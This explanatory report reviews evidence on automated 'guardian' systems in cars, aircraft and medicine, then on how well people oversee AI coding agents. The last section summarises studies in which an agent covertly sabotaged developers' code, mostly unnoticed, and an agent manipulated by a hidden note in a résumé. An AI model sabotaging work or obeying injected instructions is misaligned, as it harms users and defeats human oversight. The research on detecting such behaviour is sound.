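### Can better design keep the driver attentive?

A stricter camera system would fix the particular faults that the Ford crashes exposed. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, already sets tougher requirements for its top marks.

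| What the driver does | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Looks away continuously | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Looks away repeatedly for short periods | No warning | Warning when the glances add up to 10 seconds out of 30 |
| Looks back at the road | 0.2 seconds resets the clock | 2 seconds resets the count of repeated glances |
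| Holds a phone at the top of the wheel | System may record her as watching the road | System must detect the phone |

NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. Under the European rule, he would probably have had another warning in that time, unless he had looked back at the road for two full seconds. NTSB recommended similar rules for all new American cars with partial automation, and told Ford to keep AEB on whenever BlueCruise is running. Drivers can currently switch AEB off and keep using BlueCruise.

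Cameras monitor a driver's attention better than a steering sensor that she can satisfy by nudging the wheel. They can measure where she is looking, but not whether she expects to have to brake. The Volvo track experiment suggests that even with a perfect camera, some drivers would look straight at an obstacle and wait for the car to act.

Another approach, **cooperative steering**, lets the driver adjust the car's position in its lane without switching the system off. Ford's and Nissan's systems allow this, while those of General Motors and Tesla stop centring the car when the driver steers. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners of these makes, who watched videos of awkward situations, such as passing a pickup truck whose trailer was weaving. Owners of cars with cooperative steering were 40% to 48%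 less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel.

The researchers suggest that people become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time they do. That is plausible, but the survey measured what owners said they would do, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers. The Fords in both fatal crashes had cooperative steering, yet the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it. The NTSB notes that the benefit is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

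Google tried having people supervise self-driving cars, then gave up the approach. In 2012, before its self-driving project became Waymo, it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, for use on their commutes. The employees promised to watch the road constantly and knew that cameras were recording them. The recordings showed one employee turning round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said that others had put on makeup and that one had fallen asleep.

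Google concluded from its trial of a motorway driving system that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to take over because they have lost track of what is happening around them. It dropped the motorway product and worked on cars that would not need a driver. Google published no figures from the trial, so the trial is weaker evidence than the IIHS studies. But these drivers had better instructions than most car buyers get, and their employer was filming them. Victor and colleagues later similarly advised that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that it needs an active driver who leads and shares control.

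### Do people lean on guardians too?

A driver with a guardian still has to steer and brake, so she gets constant feedback when her attention slips. Joost de Winter of Delft University of Technology and his colleagues compared the two designs in a driving simulator with 91 people, all of whom also had a distracting visual task to do. One group supervised an automated car. A second group drove themselves, with a computer that would take over if an eye tracker showed that they were distracted. A third group drove without automation. The people supervising the automation looked away more, and failed to respond to hazards more often, than people in either of the other groups.

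The simulator drivers had little time to get used to the backup, though, and people may change their behaviour once they know something will catch their mistakes. Psychologists call this **risk compensation**. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde argued for an extreme version, in which people adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they are willing to accept. If he were right, guardians could never make driving much safer unless people also wanted to take fewer risks.

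His favourite evidence came from taxis in Munich in the 1980s. Part of a taxi fleet had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so that the driver can still steer. The rest had ordinary brakes. Over several years and about 750 crashes, the taxis with anti-lock brakes crashed no less often than the others. Observers rode as passengers without telling the drivers why, and they rated the driving in cars with anti-lock brakes as riskier. Hidden instruments also recorded more very hard braking in those cars.

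The drivers apparently offset the safety benefit by driving more aggressively. Later American research is partly consistent with this, since a 2009 NHTSA evaluation found that anti-lock brakes slightly reduced crashes overall but had almost no net effect on fatal ones. But taxi drivers in a hurry had an unusually strong reason to use better brakes to drive faster, and drivers have not cancelled out the benefit of electronic stability control in this way.

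James Hedlund, a former NHTSA official, reviewed the research in 2000 and argued that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects what they do, and if they have something to gain and are free to change. Anti-lock brakes meet these conditions because a driver can feel them working and use them to brake later on a wet road. AEB gives drivers much less opportunity to compensate because it acts at the last moment, with an alarm and a violent stop, and most drivers may never trigger it. A driver could still treat it as a reason to look at her phone a little longer.

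The direct evidence on this is limited and mostly concerns warnings. In a University of Michigan field test, 108 drivers used cars with collision and lane warnings for several weeks. The researchers found no increase in distracting activities when the warnings were on, but drivers spent slightly more time following close behind other cars. Risk compensation predicts this kind of change.

PARTS found that AEB prevents about half of collisions with the vehicle ahead. That figure already includes the effect of any drivers who follow more closely or pay less attention because they have AEB, so this compensation may have reduced the benefit but clearly has not cancelled it. However, if drivers with AEB looked at their phones more and drifted out of their lanes as a result, the figure would not include those crashes.

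### Losing the skill

Bainbridge warned that supervisors also lose the skill they need to take over. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator by turning off more and more of the automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out that an instrument had failed. Pilots who said they usually followed the flight in their heads while the automation was flying did better at these tasks.

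A person with a guardian keeps practising, which should make her skill last longer but does not guarantee it, as a 2025 study of colonoscopies in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* shows. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the video during the examination. The doctor still moves the camera, decides what is a growth and removes it, so the AI is a guardian that can only warn.

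The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without the AI, by 19 experienced doctors who had each performed more than 2,000. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients. In the three months after they had begun using the AI for other patients, the figure was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval: about 2 to 10).

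Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less focused and less thorough when they had to search without the AI. In Meyer's terms for alarms, the doctors may have learned to rely on the AI's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, and kept that habit when there was no AI to alert them.

Something other than the doctors' skill may also have changed. Even with the AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Such systems usually increase detection in randomised trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres were also busier, with about three-quarters more examinations in the later period. These changes could account for a good part of the fall, so the study is a reason to look for lost skill elsewhere, but it doesn't prove that the AI caused it here.

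The effect on a person's attention and skill probably depends more on how often a system helps than on whether it counts as a guardian. The colonoscopy system marks the screen repeatedly during ordinary work, so a doctor can come to depend on it within weeks. Automatic emergency braking may not act for years, so a driver still has to brake for herself.

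## Do guardians work in aircraft and hospitals?

Guardians can also work well outside cars, although some have done little good and one did great harm. A system that pulls fighter jets away from the ground has saved at least a dozen pilots, and an AI that flags possible mistakes in radiologists' decisions probably helps them find more breast cancers. But an automatic correction system on the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Hospital software warns doctors about prescriptions so often that they dismiss most of the warnings.

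### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious after a hard turn. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Earlier safety systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that warnings were not enough because an unconscious pilot cannot respond and a disoriented one may respond wrongly.

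The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It repeatedly predicts the path the jet would follow in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about 5 g until it is clear, according to Air Force Reserve Command. The pilot then regains control. Auto GCAS is a last-resort filter like the one in the racing study, and this manoeuvre is its only fallback action.

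The engineers ranked three principles: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which documents open-source versions for other aircraft, explains why avoiding collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose. If the system cannot verify its readings of which way up the aircraft is, it switches itself off, because a mistaken recovery could fly a healthy jet into the ground. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them.

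To find out how long the system should wait, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at their own comfort limit. They also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Lyons and colleagues use the term **nuisance budget** for the time between that limit and the last moment when a maximum-effort recovery would clear the ground. A system that acts within this period still saves the aircraft, but acts later than an alert pilot would.

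The F-16's automatic pull-up is close to the best escape any pilot could fly, so the system can wait until a pilot who was going to act would already have done so. On a motorway, a guardian that can only brake cannot wait that long, because stopping a car takes more room than swerving. The ground also stays still, unlike pedestrians and other cars. The problem is harder for slower aircraft that cannot climb as steeply, because their systems have to choose between at least three escapes: straight ahead, to the left and to the right.

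The US Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to its F-16s in September 2014, and it saved two pilots within four months, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* now credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably an older count. According to the FAA VAIL Project, F-16s had no crashes of the type the system is meant to prevent in the first eight years after installation.

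Some of these saves are easier to verify than a crash that emergency braking prevented, because nobody has to guess what the pilot would have done. Air Combat Command describes a student pilot who lost consciousness and went into a rapid descent. The instructor, watching from another jet, could not tell whether the student or the system had pulled the aircraft out, but the cockpit display recording later showed that it was the system.

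Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms contributed most to their trust. The pilots also liked the choice of manoeuvre, which matched their training, and the two arrows on the cockpit display that move together as a recovery approaches. Niedober, Cacanindin and colleagues (2014) studied the engineers and credited the close fit between their culture and the test pilots'.

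These studies explain how the designers won acceptance, but they had no comparison group, and test pilots know far more about such a system than most users. Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might use the arrows to judge how low they can fly, a form of risk compensation.

### How a guardian brought down two airliners

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, the company added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. MCAS had the structure of a guardian, although it followed a simple rule and was not an AI. The pilots flew the aircraft by hand, and MCAS was supposed to correct them only in rare situations.

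The aircraft had two of these sensors, and MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain brought it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before and landed safely after switching off the electric motor that moves the tail. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped them.

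After the crash, Boeing reminded airlines about the cut-out switches for that motor. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them in March 2019. With the motor off, the pilots had to move the tail with a hand wheel, but the engines were still near take-off power and the aircraft was going too fast for them to turn it. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

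Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a mistaken MCAS activation within about four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Once MCAS began acting wrongly, the pilots had the same job as a driver supervising partial automation, but the Lion Air crew did not know MCAS existed.

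Auto GCAS has several safeguards that the original MCAS lacked. Boeing added similar ones before American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020.

| Safeguard | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to doubtful readings | Switches itself off | Acted on one sensor without checking it against the other | Compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree |
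| Limit on the intervention | Returns control once the aircraft is clear | Could push again and again | Acts once each time the nose gets too high |
| Pilot's ability to recover from a mistake | Pulls away from the ground, which leaves more room | Could push the nose down further than pilots could counter with the control column | Pilots can always counter it with the control column |
| Pilot's knowledge of the system | Pilots get briefings, and arrows show when it is about to act | Absent from the manual | Pilots must train on it |

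Mistakes by the airlines and crews also contributed to the crashes. But a guardian has to work with ordinary crews on bad days, and the original MCAS depended on pilots acting quickly and correctly while they were already dealing with several other alarms. MCAS also shows another way the mathematical guarantee for safety filters can fail, because a false reading can make a filter apply the fallback when doing so is dangerous.

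### A second look at a mammogram

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently check each woman's X-rays. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when some radiologists used an AI system. Their paper, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covers 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites.

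The AI included a guardian, which the researchers call a safety net. The radiologist read the scan first. If she judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. She could accept or reject the suggestion. If she had already found the scan suspicious, no alert appeared.

| What happened among the 260,739 women in the AI group | Number |
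|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had judged it normal and saw an alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist changed her mind | 1,077 |
| The woman came back for more tests | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed breast cancer | 204 |

Only about 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis. But alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in 100, and a false one took little of the radiologist's time. The median reading time for scans that the AI rated highly suspicious was 99 seconds. By contrast, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* notes that an older generation of detection software led to more recalls and biopsies without finding more cancers.

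The 204 cancers were 12% of those found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, though the second reader might have caught some. Overall, they estimate that screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it (a 17.6% increase; 95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Doctors did not recall a larger share of women for more tests.

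The study was not randomised, and the size of the benefit depends heavily on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for scans that the AI had already labelled normal. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without. Much of the estimated increase came from very early growths that might never have become dangerous, and the increase in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. The alerts are firmer evidence, since 142 of the 204 cancers found after an alert were invasive.

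The same data also give a reason to let the AI do part of the work. It labelled 57% of scans as normal. The researchers estimated that if no radiologist had read those scans, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have fallen by 15%. However, the 20 cancers that radiologists in the AI group found in scans labelled normal would have been missed. Nobody tested this arrangement on patients, but the estimates suggest that acting as a guardian is not always the best use of a capable AI, especially when skilled people are scarce.

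### Checking clinicians' decisions in Kenya and Nigeria

Unlike a mammography AI, which has one narrow task, AI Consult checks almost everything a clinician does during a visit at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes in the background and rate each stage of the visit green, yellow or red. Green means no concern, and yellow means there is advice the clinician can choose to open. Red produces a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can keep her decision.

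*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda spent a long time tuning the system. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda first had the new version check decisions when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change, so the final version runs as soon as the clinician leaves each section of the notes.

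At first, red alerts appeared too often for missing details of the patient's history, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It also added the green tick, because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

Even good alerts had little effect at first. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, almost the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts, while it stayed at 40% in the other group.

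Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from a sample and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the system. Clinicians also learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared, and the share of visits that produced a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%. This is the opposite of the loss of skill that the colonoscopy study suggested, although clinicians may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts.

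These results have several weaknesses. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff helped write it. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their standard was so strict that they found treatment errors in about half of visits even with AI Consult. After eight days, 3.8% of patients said they were still unwell with AI Consult and 4.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

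*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) is a later randomised trial that tested the effect on patients more carefully. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the AI group had an estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the difference was not statistically significant, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Only about 20 patients per 1,000 had a failure at all, so that range includes a worthwhile benefit as well as none.

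Experts judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts from the trial to be safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and partly followed it in 57%. The experts thought most of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The trial included no incentives or enforcement to encourage use, which may partly explain why clinicians did not follow the advice more often.

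Some patients did benefit. A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent home a child who turned out to need a specialist and possibly surgery. Such cases may be too rare to show up in a trial this size.

NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre (2026) announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. That claim relies mainly on experts' ratings of written notes, and a study in Nigeria gives a reason to distrust such ratings. In that study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two clinics wrote a patient's care plan, read an AI's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the same patient and later judged both versions without knowing which was which.

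Academic doctors who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave no clear evidence of improvement either. The AI's advice removed some unnecessary malaria tests but added unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia.

The AI made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and health workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. A guardian that can only advise depends on the person to reject its bad advice, and these workers could not reliably do that. They also knew that their plans would not affect the patients' treatment, so they may have taken less care than usual.

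### Warnings that doctors click past

Hospitals have used a simpler guardian for decades. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of allergies, unsafe doses and dangerous combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts.

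Many of these overrides are sensible. A doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied 157,483 alerts at American clinics. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and reviewers judged about half of the overrides appropriate.

More worryingly, clinicians dismissed useful alerts almost as often as useless ones. They overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about doses for patients with weak kidneys. Reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. That would be expected if so many false alarms had led clinicians to stop reading the alerts.

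Doctors accept more drug interaction alerts when the alerts are ranked by severity. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals. At one, only serious interactions interrupted the doctor, and minor ones appeared as a note on the screen. At the other, every alert looked the same. Doctors accepted 29% of the moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts the figures were 100% and 34%, but doctors at the first hospital had no choice, because the software did not let them order both drugs.

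Blocking a doctor's order can also cause harm. *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, a combination that can cause bleeding. Doctors dropped the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 14% of the ordinary warnings. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

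### Why some guardians fail

A guardian needs more than accurate alerts to be effective. Most of AI Consult's red alerts were appropriate and most of the mammography alerts were false alarms, yet the mammography system has better evidence of benefit. One reason is that AI Consult interrupts more often. It initially produced a red alert in nearly half of visits, which leaves little time to think about each one. Responding to its alerts can also take more work. A radiologist only has to look at one marked area again, while a clinical officer may have to take more history, order another test or change a plan she has already explained.

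A guardian also needs good information about the danger. The mammography AI receives the same images as the radiologist. AI Consult and the Nigerian system receive only what the clinician records, so they cannot detect a symptom she leaves out. When Abaluck and colleagues gave their AI the symptoms the doctors had noted, its advice improved, but it closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'. Information can also become less useful when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI performed well on past British scans but needed new alert thresholds when researchers ran it live at 12 sites.

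Auto GCAS and MCAS differ most importantly in what happens when they act by mistake. An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS usually leaves the jet higher and annoys the pilot, whereas MCAS brought an airliner closer to the ground when it pushed the nose down unnecessarily. Guardians that act on their own therefore work best where one fallback action is safe in almost every situation. There is seldom such an action in medicine, because withholding a drug can harm a patient as much as giving it. This is a good reason for most medical guardians only to advise, even though clinicians will ignore some of the advice.

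## How well do people supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents miss most of the harmful actions and hidden mistakes that researchers plant to test them. They catch more when they expect trouble or can see that something has failed. Part of the problem is that agents ask their supervisors to make so many decisions. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced automatic checks that make most of those decisions instead.

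An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running computer commands, editing files or using websites. The person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, which makes it a supervised doer. Most of the evidence is about coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

### How many decisions a day?

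Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. Products turn these habits into a few standard arrangements.

Under the strictest form of supervision, the agent asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. A looser form confines the agent to a **sandbox**, a part of the computer where it can act freely, and requires approval only for actions that would reach outside it. Codex does this in its default mode, and OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A person can also let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong, or leave it alone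 and review the finished work.

These arrangements require very different amounts of attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 reached outside the sandbox and would have interrupted the user. With an automatic reviewer, only three interrupted the user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through Anthropic's public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

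Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds for eight hours, or 2,880 actions in total. Suppose also that its supervisor needs ten seconds to read and decide on each request, and that the shares above apply here.

| Arrangement | Decisions in a day | Time the person spends |
|---|---|---|
| Permission before every action | 2,880 | 8 hours |
| Confirmation when an action would leave the sandbox | About 207 | 35 minutes |
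| Confirmation of irreversible actions only | About 23 | 4 minutes |
| Automatic review, with the person as a last resort | About 1 | Under a minute |
| Watching and interrupting | None required, but 2,880 chances to step in | 8 hours |
| Review of the finished work | 1 | Depends on the work |

Approving everything takes as long as the agent's own work. Approving only sandbox requests would take thirty-five minutes, but they would arrive every two or three minutes, and many people run several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises OpenAI usage data showing that 28.6% of the company's workers regularly oversee five or more agents at once. Five agents would produce more than 1,000 sandbox requests a day, or one every 28 seconds.

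*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* concludes that people cannot approve every action when an agent takes a long series of them. It recommends requiring human decisions at defined points and loosening those requirements for agents that have proved reliable. The difficulty is that drivers stopped watching their automated cars because the cars had been reliable for so long.

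Reviewing the finished work requires the fewest decisions, but by then it is too late to block any of the agent's actions. The review can also miss harm done along the way. For example, a command that exposed a password may leave no trace in the finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for supervising agents while they run, because checking outputs does not reliably catch their errors.

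### What does a 97% approval rate mean?

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. (OpenAI gives a similar-looking figure of 99.1% for Codex, but that is how often its automatic reviewer approves actions, not how often users do.)

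A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 10 are dangerous and another 20 are harmless but unwanted. A perfect supervisor rejects those 30 and approves 97%. Someone who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will probably let all 10 dangerous ones through. Researchers can tell these two people apart by planting dangerous requests and counting how many each one rejects.

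Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely than at single commands. That may be true, but plans may also deserve rejection more often, because a plan has to match what the user wants, while most commands are routine steps towards a goal the user has already accepted.

Users' settings are better evidence that many have stopped deciding on permission requests case by case. By mid-2026, 62% of Claude Code users had bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a setting that lets the agent run almost any program it writes.

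People who supervise an AI agent carefully in one way may not do so in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not, so knowing about the danger was not enough to make people check. The sample was not representative, and heavier users may hear about more incidents, which could explain the difference between the two groups.

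Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not explain what the command would do (some cases involved both).

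*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions may be doing so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish, rather than because they trust it more. A product that gives an agent more freedom because the user has approved everything so far could therefore be responding to the user's fatigue.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

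Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting only partly support that. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Other users had got enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Steering the work in these ways is useful, but it isn't evidence that users would notice a dangerous command. Interrupting also works only if there is time. A user can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before the user has read it.

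The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are becoming more important as tasks get longer. In May 2026, more than 70% of Codex users gave it at least one task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

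### Do people notice planted errors?

Anthropic tested whether people reject dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

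Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Part of the decline over a session may also have occurred because people who click quickly see more requests and so made up more of the later results. The testers were still not approving blindly, since they rejected the dangerous command about four and a half times as often as ordinary users reject ordinary requests.

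People do much better when they are looking for danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed only about one threat in three across 40,000 plays of a browser game about approving agents' commands. The game was not a controlled study, and its author accepts that some commands were ambiguous. But the contrast resembles the one in the experiments with driving clips, where people overlooked far more hazards when hazards were rare.

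A mistake in finished work can be harder to see than a dangerous command. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but broke one of the stated requirements in the other two. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

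Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking supervisors whether they were sure would not have helped much. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the gap doesn't show that slowing down would have been enough.

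A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but if attention does fade after a single success, that would be a serious problem with an agent that usually succeeds.

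Detection rates were lowest when the agent was working against the user. In *Coding With "Enemy"*, more than 100 developers worked for about five hours with an agent that was sabotaging their project, and 94% did not notice. In one condition, a monitoring program warned the developers, but 56% still accepted the malicious code. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people in nine situations, such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent manipulated by a hidden note in a résumé. Only 8.6% noticed that something was wrong and 2.7% correctly identified it, although three-quarters had said they were confident they could notice AI risks.

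Better displays have not yet stopped people from missing agents' errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster than with the usual log of steps, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were with the log. The test was too small to rule out a modest improvement in accuracy.

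### When does adding a person help?

One test of supervision is whether the person and the agent together do better than the agent alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI.

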